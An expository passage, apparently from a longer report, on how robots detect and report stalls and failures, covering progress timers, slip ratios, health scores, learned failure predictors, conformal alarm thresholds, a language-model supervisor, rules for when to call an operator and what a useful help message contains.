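Someone might object that this section overstates the harm of stalls, because a robot in trouble ought to stop. A stationary robot can't run anyone over, and a slipping track does no further damage to the cable once it stops turning. Engineers use the term "minimal risk condition" for the stable, stopped state that an automated vehicle should reach when it cannot continue. If the Wuhan cars stopped because they had lost their link, they may have done what their designers intended. No injuries were reported, and an industry insider quoted by FintecDaily said the stop was probably a safety measure by the system.

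A robot can also do serious harm by trying to reach a better place to stop. Gioino recalls that in October 2023 a driverless Cruise car dragged a pedestrian 20 feet. The car had stopped after hitting her, then dragged her when it moved again to pull over. A rule that a robot must always clear the road would not have protected her.

The objection holds for the pump hall and for most warehouses and car parks, where nothing fast is approaching and the robot blocks nobody's way out. It doesn't hold for a live expressway lane, and it wouldn't hold for a delivery robot on a level crossing or a cleaning robot in front of a fire exit. Some machines also can't just stop. A drone has to land, and a legged robot may fall over if it cuts power to its legs.

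"Minimal" also means minimal compared with the alternatives, and the comparison depends on how long the robot will be standing there. In the earlier example, a robotaxi stopped in a fast lane could expect 0.001 collisions a minute. Suppose that it could instead creep to the hard shoulder with a faulty sensor, at a one-off risk of 0.01, and be safe once there. Then stopping at once is better if

0.001 × T < 0.01

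that is, if someone will clear the car within ten minutes. With help five minutes away, as the screen in one Wuhan car promised, it should stay where it is. If the wait will be two hours, staying put carries 12 times the risk of moving. So whether the stop is safe depends partly on whether anybody knows about it. A car that has lost its link cannot count on a quick rescue, and so has more reason to get out of the lane while it still can.

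Tech Brew (2026) noted that robotaxis are generally designed to pull over somewhere safe when something goes wrong, and it was unclear why these had not. Zhu told Wang that the cars should ideally have been able to reach the roadside. China's new standard would require a car to use its own systems to handle the loss of remote help.

The accident statistics seem at first to support the objection. Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, as Fortune reported in November. The count covers crashes that involved Waymo's cars, so it should include any in which a driver was hurt running into a stopped one. If these stops were injuring large numbers of people, the total could hardly be so low.

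But the figure compares Waymo's cars with human drivers, so it doesn't show whether stopping is as safe as pulling over. If nine of those 18 crashes had involved a stopped car, the overall result would be just as good, but those nine would still be worth preventing. The figure also isn't evidence about Baidu's cars, which run on a different system.

A count of injury crashes also leaves out most of the harm described here. It would include nothing from the evening in Wuhan, where the police reported no injuries, despite the collisions and the people who spent up to two hours in live traffic. It would not include a patient's longer wait for an ambulance either. Cars with human drivers break down in bad places too, but the driver is there to phone for help and warn the traffic, and it doesn't happen to 100 of them in the same city at once. Judging whether stopping is safe requires knowing how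 long each stop lasted, what kind of road it was on, and whether anyone hit the car or an emergency vehicle had to wait behind it.

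## Why do robots fail to report difficulty, and how can they detect it?

To report a difficulty, a robot's software has to detect it, classify it as something the operator should know about, and send a message. The link may lose the message, but in many cases the robot never sends one.

### Causes on the robot's side

The simplest reason a robot fails to report a problem is that it has no sensor that can detect it. If the pump-hall robot can measure its movement only by the turns of its tracks, even better software could not distinguish a slipping track from a gripping one.

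Other robots detect each failure but don't count them. Retrying makes sense after one missed grasp, but if the software treats the tenth miss like the first, the robot will keep trying until it runs out of time or someone checks on it. *Body and Soul* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated robot arm that repeatedly tried to lift toast out of a toaster while both slices stayed in their slots.

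A robot can also compensate for a fault so well that nothing seems wrong until the correction reaches its limit. If a track starts to drag, a speed controller sends more current to the motor. The speed stays normal, so a display that shows only speed looks normal too.

Sometimes the robot stops for a good reason but does not pass the reason on, as happened at the Plexiglas panel in 2002.

Finally, a robot may wrongly report success. Software often marks a step as done once it has sent the commands, without checking the result, so a robot can file photographs of bare wall as a completed inspection. Robots with learned behaviour can similarly continue after a step has failed. *SAFE* (2025), a study of failure detection, shows simulated arms that miss an object and then go on to "place" it. One of the robots that Shen and colleagues studied had to put two pieces of broccoli in a pot and then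 stir, but it started stirring with one piece still on the counter.

The pump-hall robot needs another sensor, and the arm at the toaster needs a limit on retries. The robot at the Plexiglas only needed to report the sonar reading it already had.

### Silent compensation and Flight 006

The psychologist Donald Norman made the classic case against silent compensation in *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989), a paper for a Royal Society meeting, published in 1990. He thought the real problem was that automatic equipment gave people too little feedback, though many people at the time blamed accidents on too much automation.

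He asked readers to imagine a captain who hands control of an aircraft to the autopilot, and another who hands it to the first officer. Either way, the captain is no longer flying. If the aircraft begins to pull to one side, the autopilot corrects without reporting it. A first officer would probably mention having to correct more and more, and the captain would start looking for the reason.

Norman also described a case that did not involve automation. In 1979 a commuter aircraft crashed on Cape Cod after its captain became incapacitated on the approach. The first officer made the required callouts and got no answer, but this captain rarely answered, so the silence did not seem odd. Similarly, an operator can learn something from a robot's silence only if the robot normally sends messages.

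Norman's main example of compensation was China Airlines Flight 006, a Boeing 747 flying from Taipei to Los Angeles on 19 February 1985. In his short account, the outer right engine slowly lost power and the autopilot compensated until it no longer could, which left the crew no time to work out the cause.

The NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) gives a different account of what the crew knew. The flight engineer saw that the engine was not responding and later told the captain that it had flamed out. The captain was fully aware of the engine problem, but the autopilot masked the approaching loss of control.

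This autopilot could not use the rudder, so it kept the wings level by turning the control wheel left, at first by 6 to 10 degrees and eventually by about 23. The captain did not have his hands on the wheel and was watching the airspeed fall. He disconnected the autopilot 3 minutes and 40 seconds after the uneven thrust began to take effect. By then the aircraft had rolled more than 45 degrees to the right. It fell from 41,000 feet to 9,500 before he regained control. All 274 people on board survived, two of them with serious injuries.

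Flight 006 is therefore a weaker example of an unnoticed fault than Norman's summary suggests, but it is a good example of a crew not noticing that a system is close to its limit. Similarly, a robot operator could know that a track is dragging something but not that the motor has almost no torque left.

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor his instruments, and listed over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. An instrument beside the airspeed indicator showed the plane's bank. Norman accepted that the information was in the cockpit, but complained that nothing drew anyone's attention to it. He described an informal simulator run based on another incident, a fuel leak in which the autopilot had also turned the wheel to compensate. The officer taking part had read the accident report but still missed the wheel's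 position. One informal run is weak evidence, but it suggests that telling people to look harder has limits.

Norman argued that designers leave feedback out because the automation itself does not need it. A designer asked to build a device that holds an aircraft level has finished once it does so. Feedback matters only when the device can no longer keep the aircraft level.

He also admitted that good feedback is hard to design. Any competent programmer could write a warning for excessive wheel correction, but nobody knew how to make a machine notice oddities in general, and a separate alarm for every instrument was already driving crews to distraction. For a robot, the specific warning is still worth having. A simple measure is

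u = correction in use / greatest correction available

Suppose that the pump-hall robot's track motor normally uses 30% of its available torque. An alert sent when torque stays above 60% for ten seconds would reach the operator while the robot could still drive away, whereas an alert sent at 100% would arrive when the track had already jammed.

### Timers and motion checks

The simplest general detector is a progress timer. The software measures the robot's distance from its goal, resets the timer whenever that distance shrinks, and raises an alert if the timer runs out.

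A robot rocking back and forth in a rut gets closer to its goal on every forward swing, so a detector that compares each distance only with the previous one would count the rocking as progress. Shen and colleagues instead compare each distance with the smallest one so far. Their arm counts as progressing only if its hand comes at least 2 cm nearer to its target than at any earlier point in that phase of the task, or if the phase is complete. For one robot, they set the limit at 120 control steps, or six seconds, without progress.

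For others, they derived the limit from successful runs. They found the longest stretch without apparent movement in each run, took the value that 95% of runs stayed below, and multiplied it by 1.5. For example, if that value were 20 seconds, the limit would be 30 seconds. Designers should also stop the timer while the robot is waiting on purpose, such as for a lift, and show the operator that it is waiting.

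A progress timer gives no cause, and it is only as good as its measure of distance. In the pump hall, the robot's estimated position moves along the route while the track slips, so the timer keeps resetting. The software needs to compare the motion that it commanded with the motion that took place. For a driven wheel, engineers use the slip ratio

s = (ωr − v) / (ωr)

where ω is the wheel's speed of rotation in radians per second, r its radius and v the actual forward speed of the robot. A wheel that rolls without slipping has s = 0, and one that spins while the robot stands still has s = 1. If the pump-hall robot's tracks run at 0.5 metres per second and its body moves at 0.1, then s is 0.8.

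The value of v has to come from something other than the wheels, such as a camera that tracks the floor or a laser scan of the walls. The ratio also has no value when the wheel is not turning, because the formula then divides by zero, so it can't detect a jammed track. For that, the software has to compare the command with the wheel speed as well. Together, these readings go some way towards a diagnosis:

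| Command | Wheels or tracks | Motor current | Body | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive | Turning | Normal | Moving | Normal driving |
| Drive | Turning | Any | Still | Slipping, or the body is resting on an obstacle |
| Drive | Still | High | Still | Jammed |
| Drive | Still | Near zero | Still | Electrical fault, or a safety stop has cut the power |
| None | Still | Near zero | Still | Waiting, planning or a software fault |

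Motion checks can't separate the possibilities in the last row. That takes a report on the state of the software.

### Robot vitals

A robot can have several mild problems at once, none severe enough to trigger an alarm by itself. In *Robot Vitals and Robot Health*, Ramesh, Stolkin and Chiou (2022) borrowed an idea from hospitals, where staff combine pulse, temperature and other signs into a single score. They chose five "vitals" for a wheeled robot and converted each into a number between 0 and 1, which they call the probability that the robot is "suffering".

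The first vital is how quickly the robot is approaching its goal. The second is sudden jolts, which suggest that it may tip over. The third is the growth of the gap between two estimates of its position, one from the wheels alone and one that combines several sensors. This gap widens when the wheels spin without moving the robot, so the vital serves much the same purpose as the slip ratio. If the gap keeps changing for t seconds, the probability is 0.2t, which reaches 1 after five seconds.

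The fourth vital is speed. It counts the seconds for which the robot is almost still, or faster than its normal maximum, and converts them with

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.5(t − 2.5)))

This gives 2% immediately, 50% after 2.5 seconds and 98% after 5 seconds. The fifth vital is laser scanner noise, which can make a robot detect obstacles that are not there.

The formula for speed assumes that the robot should be moving. That was reasonable in the experiments, where the robot only had to drive from A to B. But a rescue robot that spends half its time standing still as part of its work would often appear to be in difficulty when it was not.

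Ramesh and colleagues average the vitals into one probability, p, and define the robot's health over a period as the sum of p × log p. In simulation, they ran 15 trials in each condition, with rough ground, laser noise or both. With neither, the robot took 40 seconds on average and its mean health was −0.7. With both, health fell to between −1.22 and −1.48. The correlation between health and the time taken was −0.93, where −1 would mean that lower health always went with a slower run. On a real robot, with a high-friction mat, obstacles and laser noise, the correlation was −0.77. The real robot had no sensor for jolts, so they used only four vitals.

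These correlations are strong, but some connection was inevitable because a robot that slows or stops has a lower health score and takes longer. The experiments did not measure how many alarms would have been false. Health dropped below −1.4 in some trials when the robot got stuck, which is promising. It also dropped, though not as far, when a robot slowed to plan a route around obstacles, which is normal behaviour.

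Another problem with the formula is that p × log p is zero both when p is 0 and when p is 1. If a robot has four vitals, each either 0 (good) or 1 (bad), then using natural logarithms, one bad vital gives a health of −0.35 at that moment, two also give −0.35, three give −0.22, and four give 0, the same as a perfect robot. The trials may never have come near that extreme, but a designer who wants an alarm would do better to use p itself, or the separate vitals, which also hold some evidence about the cause.

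*Design of a Health Monitoring System for a Planetary Exploration Rover* (2024) adapts the idea with four vitals, one of which is the rate of change of the voltage the software commands for the motors. This comes close to what Norman wanted, because if the controller has to raise the voltage to hold its speed, the change should appear in this vital before the speed drops.

### Failure predictors for learned robots

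A wheeled robot can compare its commanded speed with its real speed, but a robot arm that has learned to fold towels has no such simple reference and can fail while moving smoothly. Many of these arms run on a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. According to *SAFE*, these learned controllers, called policies, succeed 80–90% of the time on tasks they have trained on, but only 30–60% on new ones.

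*SAFE* predicts failure from the policy's internal features instead of the scene. When a policy was failing, these features tended to fall in the same region whatever the task. *SAFE* trains a small network on successful and failed runs to turn the features into a failure score. Computing the score adds less than a millisecond to each step.

On simulated tasks that were not in its training data, the predictor had a ROC-AUC of 78%, meaning that a randomly chosen failed run scored higher than a randomly chosen successful one 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best rival method reached 74%. On a real arm, one alarm came after the policy had frozen and another after an object had slipped out of the gripper. These alarms detected failures rather than predicting them, but they would still be useful to an operator.

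Failed runs are hard to collect, and nobody can stage every possible failure. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen et al., 2025) presents FAIL-Detect, a system trained only on successful runs. It learns what success looks like and gives a high score to anything unfamiliar. The paper reports a balanced accuracy (the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged) of about 76% in simulation and 74% on real arms. These figures use the best of several scoring methods in each setting, so someone who had to choose a method in advance should expect lower accuracy.

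This approach can mistake an unfamiliar situation for a failing one. A robot that folds a green towel for the first time may fold it well. In *SAFE*'s tests, the best FAIL-Detect score, adapted to use failed runs too, reached 71% on unseen tasks. Learning from successes alone is probably good enough for a robot that does one job in one place, but examples of failure seem worth collecting for a robot that takes new instructions every day.

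Some of these test results may also overstate how well the predictors work. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) points out that in many simulated tests a successful run ends as soon as the task is done, while a failed one continues to the time limit. In the paper's own tests, successes took a median of 13 planning steps and failures 28, and run length alone separated them perfectly. When limited to the first five steps of every run, four detectors scored between 0.44 and 0.63, where 0.5 is chance.

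They had not checked whether other published detectors share the problem. One version of the *SAFE* predictor adds up its scores over the run, so a long run could score highly just for being long. A second version does not add them up and did almost as well, at 77%, which is some reassurance. A progress timer already measures the length of a run, so a learned predictor is worth having only if it raises the alarm earlier than a timer or catches failures that a timer would miss.

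Newer work tries to find the moment when a run goes wrong. *FailureSpot* (2026) scores each instant instead of the whole run, which could let an operator go straight to the right part of the video. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines two detectors and raises an alarm if either one does, but this can also increase false alarms. If two detectors each raise false alarms on 5% of good runs, and do so independently, the pair will raise them on nearly 10%.

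### How a conformal threshold works

A system needs a threshold to decide when a failure score should trigger an alarm. Most of these systems set it from past successful runs, using a statistical method called conformal prediction.

*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) has the simplest method of setting the threshold, which is to use the highest score reached in any of 19 successful runs. If a 20th successful run takes place under the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to have any rank among the 20, so the chance that it ranks first and sets off a false alarm is 1 in 20, or 5%.

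In general, with n successful runs and a tolerated false alarm rate of α, the threshold is the k-th lowest of the n values, where

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

With 19 runs and α = 0.05, k is 19. The method doesn't assume the scores follow a particular distribution, which is much of its appeal.

*SAFE*, FAIL-Detect and *FailureSpot* use a threshold that changes during the run, because scores naturally rise and fall as the robot reaches, grasps and places. At each moment, the threshold is the average score of successful runs at that point plus a margin. The margin is wide enough that a new successful run should stay below the threshold throughout with probability 1 − α.

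The guarantee in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) limits false alarms on successful runs, but it does not set a minimum for how many failures the robot will catch. A detector that produced random numbers would satisfy this guarantee while catching about 5% of failures.

The 5% is also an average over all the sets of 19 runs that the engineers might have collected. The true rate is higher for an unlucky set. It exceeds 10% if all 19 runs fall in the lower nine-tenths of the range, which has a probability of 0.9^19, or about 14%. More calibration runs would reduce this risk.

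A bigger problem is that conditions change. When Xu and colleagues gave their real robots unfamiliar starting conditions, such as a crumpled towel beside a blue spatula, but kept the old thresholds, some methods marked nearly every run as a failure, including the successful ones. Xu and colleagues suggest that those successes were so slow and jerky that perhaps they should have counted as failures. Thresholds based on successful runs in the new conditions worked better, but setting them requires collecting those runs first.

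In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tried to prepare the predictor for such changes by adding clutter and rewording instructions in the runs used for training and calibration. They then tested it in altered scenes. On a real arm with one policy, this raised the F1 score from 0.41 to 0.54, and with a second policy it rose from 0.75 to 0.81. F1 combines the share of alarms that are real with the share of failures caught.

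The gains look real, but with the first policy neither version of the predictor beat a rule that always predicts failure. In the same comparison, that rule scores 0.73 with the first policy and 0.77 with the second, because more than half of the runs failed. The predictors' scores are averages over a wide range of thresholds, and a well-chosen threshold might do better.

### A general model as supervisor

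Norman thought that a machine would need to understand what the equipment was supposed to be doing in order to detect trouble in general. General AI models can now attempt this. In November 2026, Shen and colleagues published RoboHarness-Zero, a system in which a general model monitors a robot policy and intervenes when progress stalls.

The policy, Xiaomi-Robotics-1, controlled a simulated robot in 200 kitchen scenes covering 50 tasks. The supervisor, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, received no examples or scripts for the tasks. It made its own plan from the instruction and normally checked the camera pictures after every eight seconds of simulated movement to see whether the robot had progressed on the current step. If not, it could reword the instruction. After two failed attempts on the same step, it could briefly take over the arm.

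This kind of supervisor can detect failures that a slip sensor can't. Shen and colleagues estimated that 43% of an earlier set of failures came from choosing the wrong object or losing track of the task. A robot that picks up a knife when it should have picked up the peeler shows no physical sign of trouble.

Without supervision, the policy succeeded in 115 of the 200 scenes, and with Astra it succeeded in 141. Astra turned 37 of the 85 failures (44%) into successes, but also turned 11 of the 115 successes into failures.

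Supervision does not fully account for either Astra's 37 rescues or the 11 lost successes, because the same policy can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. As a control, the researchers reran the scenes without a supervising model and repeated the original instruction every eight seconds. The policy succeeded in 17 of the 85 scenes it had failed before and failed in 19 of the 115 it had solved. The 17 new successes included 15 of Astra's rescues, so the other 22 rescues are better evidence that supervision helped. All 11 lost successes also failed in the control. Astra had intervened in every one of them, so it may have caused some of the losses, but the policy might have failed those scenes anyway.

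In three of the 11, a corrective grasp missed and a flaw in the takeover tool then kept the gripper closed, so the robot could not try again. Another intervention may have been a false stall alert: the robot was already stirring corn with a spatula when Astra instructed it to fetch the spatula. Stirring can trigger a false alert from any progress timer because the hand circles without getting closer to anything.

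The system raised a stall alert in 35 of the 48 scenes that failed both with and without Astra, but the study does not show how many stalls the system missed, because nobody had labelled every real stall. The study also did not test whether the supervisor can recognise a finished job, since the simulator ended each run as soon as the task succeeded. The alerts went to the supervising model, not to a person. The system was also slow. Astra handled an average of 71 requests per run, and waiting for its answers took up 87% of the running time. A weaker model, GPT-6.1 Sol, rescued 23 failures, only six more than the control with no model.

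Detecting a failure was often easier than fixing it. Shen and colleagues examined 35 failed attempts at a step in the runs that Sol supervised, and 22 remained unfinished after the system stepped in. *RESCUE* (2026) therefore argues that researchers should test a monitor together with the responses its alarms trigger, since an early, correct alarm is of little use if the response doesn't work.

The response can also do harm, and this matters more as the robot improves. Shen and colleagues calculate that if a policy already succeeds 95% of the time, a supervisor that rescues 43.5% of its failures must preserve about 98% of its successes to keep the overall success rate from falling.

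### Why most alarms can be false

The same arithmetic applies to alarms that go to a person. Suppose that a robot gets into difficulty in 2% of its episodes, and that its detector catches 95% of these but also raises a false alarm in 5% of the episodes that are going well. That is a much better detector than most of those described here. In 10,000 episodes the results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
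|---|---|---|---|
| **Difficulty** | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| **No difficulty** | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| **Total** | 680 | 9,320 | 10,000 |

Only 190 of the 680 alarms (about 28%) are real. There are so many good episodes that false alarms from a small share of them outnumber the real alarms from all the bad ones.

This effect is hard to see in laboratory tests because researchers usually include plenty of failures. If half the episodes were failures, 95% of the same detector's alarms would be real. A weaker detector that caught 76% of difficulties and raised false alarms in 24% of good episodes would have a balanced accuracy of 76%, like the best results from FAIL-Detect in simulation. If 2% of episodes involved difficulty, about one in sixteen of its alarms would be real.

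The detector may still be worth using even though only 28% of its alarms are real. An operator who checked a random episode would find the robot in difficulty one time in 50, and an alarm raises that to more than one in four. An episode with no alarm has about a one in 900 chance of being in difficulty. Whether 190 real alarms justify 490 false ones depends on how much a call burdens the operator and how much a missed stall harms everyone else.

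Designers can increase the share of alarms that are real by lowering the false alarm rate. At 1.9% instead of 5%, with the same detection rate, half the alarms would be real. They can also add a second detector that runs only after the first raises an alarm. If both had the same error rates and made independent mistakes, about 88% of the alarms that passed both would be real, but missed difficulties would rise from 10 to about 20. Independence is hard to achieve, since two detectors that use the same camera may both fail when someone turns off the lights. A slip sensor and a model that uses camera images probably make different mistakes.

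## When should a robot call its operator, and what should it say?

When a robot's software detects a possible problem, the robot can call the operator or continue without help. Calling too often wastes the operator's time, but calling too rarely leaves stalls undiscovered. Whether the robot should call depends on how likely the problem is and how much harm would result from calling or from not calling.

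### The calling rule

Let p be the probability that the robot is in difficulty, C the cost of a call, and L the loss if the robot is in difficulty and stays silent. A call costs C whether or not the difficulty is real. Silence costs nothing if the robot is fine and L if it isn't, so its average cost is p × L. The robot should call when p × L is greater than C, which means when

p > C / L

Suppose that a call takes 20 seconds of the pump-hall operator's time, and an unreported stall wastes 600 seconds of work because nobody would otherwise check the robot for ten minutes. The threshold is then 20/600, or about 3%. At that threshold, 29 out of 30 calls would be unnecessary, but all 30 together would take ten minutes, the same amount of time that the one missed stall would have wasted.

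The rule counts a second of the operator's time as equal to a second of the robot's. If the operator's time is worth five times as much, the threshold rises to 17%. It also rises when other robots are waiting for the same person, or when false alarms have taught the operator to ignore real ones. It falls if the robot is standing in a fast lane, where L can be far greater than lost work. The software needs an actual probability for p, which the raw score from a failure detector usually isn't.

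If a call resolves a real difficulty with probability h, the threshold becomes C / (h × L). If h is 0.5, the threshold doubles to about 7%.

The rule's main weakness is that it compares calling now only with never calling, although a robot can often wait a few seconds before deciding. In the earlier example, 2% of stops are faults and normal pauses last 8 seconds on average. If the robot's software can't tell faults from normal pauses either, the probability of a fault passes 3% about four seconds after the robot stops. A call at that point would interrupt the operator during 59% of normal pauses. The lost work and the operator's time would together come to about 12 seconds per stop, which is no better than never calling.

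Waiting one more second costs a second of work if the robot is stuck. If the pause is normal, there is roughly a one in eight chance that it will end in that second and save a 20-second call, which is worth 2.5 seconds on average. Waiting is therefore worthwhile as long as

p × 1 < (1 − p) × 2.5

or until p reaches 71%, about 38 seconds after the stop. The average cost falls to 1.3 seconds per stop, and the robot calls during fewer than 1% of normal pauses.

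The robot should call sooner if delay does damage. If a slipping track is wearing through a cable, so that each second of delay is as bad as losing 20 seconds of work, the threshold drops to 11%, which the robot reaches after about 14 seconds. The simple 3% rule suits decisions where waiting reveals nothing, such as whether to drive down a slope that the robot may be unable to climb again.

### Robots that ask when they are unsure

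KnowNo, which Allen Ren and colleagues at Princeton University and Google DeepMind presented in 2023, was an early method for deciding when a robot that plans with a large language model should ask a person for help. It deals with unclear instructions, not with stalls. Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there is a metal bowl and a plastic one. The language model lists possible next actions and scores each one. KnowNo keeps the actions that score above a threshold, which it sets by conformal prediction from examples with known answers. If only one action is left, the robot carries it out, but if several are left, it asks a person to choose.

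The threshold for asking depends on the success rate the designer wants and doesn't account for how much a question burdens the operator. A robot may therefore ask which of two bowls to use even when either would do.

Much of the later work tries to reduce unnecessary questions. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes one method that improves the language model's reasoning before the threshold is set, and another that retrains the model so that fewer actions pass it. According to *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026), poor scores let too many options through, so the robot asks too often. Its method separately estimates what the person wants and which of the robot's possible movements would achieve it. This helps the robot recognise that it may have no suitable movement, for example when every movement it is considering would put a block into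 the same hole.

Other methods apply to vision-language-action models. *INSIGHT* (2025) tracks how uncertain the model is about each small unit of its output and uses how that uncertainty changes over time to decide when the robot should ask for help. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation* sets its threshold by running whole tasks and checking whether they succeed, because an uncertain movement early on can affect everything after it. This is closer to the calling rule because it measures how uncertainty affects the task.

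### When people step in without a request

An operator can also intervene unprompted. For *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, asked 27 people (11 novices, 11 with intermediate experience and 5 experienced) to supervise a robot exploring four simulated tunnels. Everyone watched the same recorded run in each tunnel and could intervene once per tunnel by placing a point on the map for the robot to drive to. The researchers then simulated what the robot would have done next. They measured the timing of each intervention against a baseline of ten seconds after the robot got stuck at a planned trouble spot.

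Novices stepped in significantly earlier than the intermediate and experienced groups, usually on an obvious sign such as the robot stopping near a wall. More experienced people gave the robot longer to free itself. After a novice intervened, the area the robot covered was not significantly different from what it covered alone, but it covered more when people in the other two groups intervened. In one tunnel the robot did best without any help. Novices still rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10, compared with 6.8 for experienced people and 4.2 for the intermediate group, though only 19 participants gave ratings.

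The timing result is probably less certain than it looks. The statistical tests appear to treat the 108 interventions as if 108 different people had made them, when each person made four.

Afterwards, 25 of the 27 said they would help if the robot asked, and the other two had no preference. Most wanted the robot to ask. Experienced people seemed more willing to step in unasked, but the study found no significant effect of expertise on this preference, and five people were probably too few to show one. The researchers conclude that a system needs both requests from the robot and the freedom to intervene without one. That freedom matters whatever people prefer, because a robot cannot ask for help with a difficulty that its software has not detected.

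### Learning when help is worth asking for

Members of the same group then trained a robot to decide when to ask for help. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026), the software learned from records of 134 simulated runs to estimate how well the robot would progress by itself and how much human help would achieve. The training rewarded requests that led to newly explored ground and penalised requests that went unanswered when the robot turned out to manage without help.

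Twenty people, mostly novices, then supervised a real Spot robot outdoors in three ten-minute sessions. In one session the robot made no requests. In another it followed a fixed rule and called if it had moved less than 4 cm in 12 seconds or had explored nothing new in 10 seconds. In the remaining session it used the learned policy. Throughout, the participants also had to check photographs of objects the robot had detected.

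| | No requests | Fixed rule | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Requests per session | none | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Requests that led to an intervention and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Workload score (lower is better) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The robot made 37% fewer requests with the learned policy than with the fixed rule, and it explored 14% more ground. Participants said that they did not have to watch constantly because the robot sent requests, and that the requests were most useful while they were busy with the photographs. Their trust in the robot did not differ significantly between the sessions. The study covers one task at one site, so a different job might need new training.

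A policy of this kind could also create unreported stalls. Jiang and colleagues found that, under the policy, a robot unlikely to recover alone asked for help more often when help looked likely to work. This suggests that a robot stuck beyond help would ask less often. That saves the operator a pointless call, but the operator may still need to know about the stall, for example to send a second robot to the rooms the first will never reach. Designers could avoid this problem by having the robot interrupt the operator only when help is worth having, but show every suspected stall on its status line.

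### What a useful message contains

A robot can call on much weaker evidence if its messages are clear. If the message is only "error" and the operator has to find out what happened, a call might take 120 seconds of the operator's time instead of 20, which would raise the threshold for calling from 3% to 20%.

A useful message gives the robot's state, the likely cause, the evidence for that cause, the action wanted and the deadline. When the cable jams the pump-hall robot's track, its status line might read only "error". A better message would be:

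| Part | Message |
|---|---|
| **State** | Stopped between pumps 3 and 4 since 02:14. Four of 11 gauges photographed. |
| **Likely cause** | Left track jammed, probably by a cable. |
| **Evidence** | Left motor current is high but the track is not turning. The camera image from 02:13 shows a cable on the floor ahead. |
| **Action wanted** | Check the image and send a technician. Do not reverse, as this could wind the cable tighter. |
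| **Deadline** | Gauge photographs are due at 06:00. The battery will last until 05:30. The motors will stay off until someone answers. |

The robot should send evidence with its diagnosis because the diagnosis may be wrong. If it reports a cable but the image shows a clean floor, the operator has a reason to doubt the report. If the software has no good explanation, "cause unknown" followed by the motor readings is more useful than a confident guess.

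Operators can misjudge a robot's situation when these parts are missing. *A Framework for Dynamic Situational Awareness in Human Robot Teams* (Senaratne, Tian et al., 2025) draws on interviews with 16 people who worked with robots in jobs such as search and rescue, mine inspection and fruit picking. Some were confused by ambiguously worded errors and warnings. One, who shared a workspace with a robot that made aircraft parts, thought the robot was broken when it was planning, and disrupted the job by intervening. Others found the ground hard to judge on their screen, so they took over from a search robot that was slowly climbing a rocky slope and forced it upwards. It rolled over and broke the drone on its back.

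The requests these operators said they would like from a robot have several parts in common. In one example, the robot reports that it has failed once to cross a piece of ground and asks whether to try again. In another, it reports a high concentration of gas in the direction it was told to take and asks whether it should still go.

*Explainable AI for Robot Failures* (2021), by Devleena Das, Siddhartha Banerjee and Sonia Chernova, tested explanations of why a household robot had failed to pick up or place an object. Non-experts were best at identifying the fault and its solution when the explanation included the context of the failure and the robot's previous actions. By this standard, a message that says only "Could not pick up the cup" would not tell the operator enough.

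*Reactive or Proactive?* (Gregory LeMasurier and colleagues, 2024) found that people trusted a robot more when it predicted failures and explained them in advance than when it explained them afterwards. They also rated the advance explanations as more understandable and timely. An early message leaves people time to act, though these ratings do not show that they would repair faults better.

Whether a robot's request for help succeeds can depend on what the helper already knows. *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (Ekpo, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) describes an online game in which one player writes a robot's request for help and others try to carry it out. The tasks included driving the robot to a hidden goal and connecting two of its parts. Some helpers saw extra information, such as the names of the parts or the driving controls. On 321 requests that both groups received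 with the same wording, informed helpers succeeded 76.9% of the time and uninformed helpers 60.1%.

The gap remained even though the writers knew what information their readers might lack. There was also a gap with language models, where informed helpers succeeded 73.9% of the time and uninformed helpers 57.5%. In the repair task, uninformed helpers did better when a request described a part's colour or shape as well as naming it. The players could not ask questions, which a remote operator usually can, so the gap may be smaller in practice. But it is still a good reason to write "the black cable under the left track" instead of a fault code, especially if the operator will pass the message on to a technician who has never seen the robot.

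### Should the screen centre on a map or on video?

A message also has to fit with the rest of the screen. In *LASSOing HRI*, Drury, Keyes and Yanco compared a screen built around a three-dimensional map with one built around video. Eight people with search-and-rescue experience used each system for 25 minutes to look for victims in a test arena, and said aloud what they were thinking. The researchers classified 192 of their statements by whether they showed good or poor awareness in the five LASSO categories: the robot's location, activities, surroundings and status, and the overall mission.

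The video-centred screen was better for awareness of activities, which included noticing whether the robot was moving. About 15% of statements showed good awareness of activities with video, against 6% with the map, and this was the only significant difference (p = 0.02). Operators could see that the robot had stopped more easily from video than from a symbol on a map. As at RoboCup, though, they were driving or directing the robot and so expected it to move.

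Drury and colleagues also conclude that the map was better for location and status, but the evidence is weak. For status, the map's advantage in positive statements is only two statements against one. The video-centred robot also had lights and a second camera, so the systems differed in more than layout.

The most common mistake about the robot's status was not realising that it was in a safe mode, which stopped it close to obstacles. One operator insisted, "C'mon, I know I can fit through that hole," while the safe mode was stopping the robot. A message such as "stopped by safe mode, obstacle 20 cm to the right" would show why the robot had stopped, which neither a map nor video does.

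### Showing what the robot's software has concluded

The safe-mode case suggests that operators need to know about the robot's software as well as its surroundings. *Cognitive Telepresence in Human-Robot Interactions* (Harutyunyan, Manohar and colleagues, 2012) calls this cognitive telepresence. It defines the term as the user's understanding of, and control over, the robot's cognition, meaning its model of the world, its goal, its decisions and the methods that produce them.

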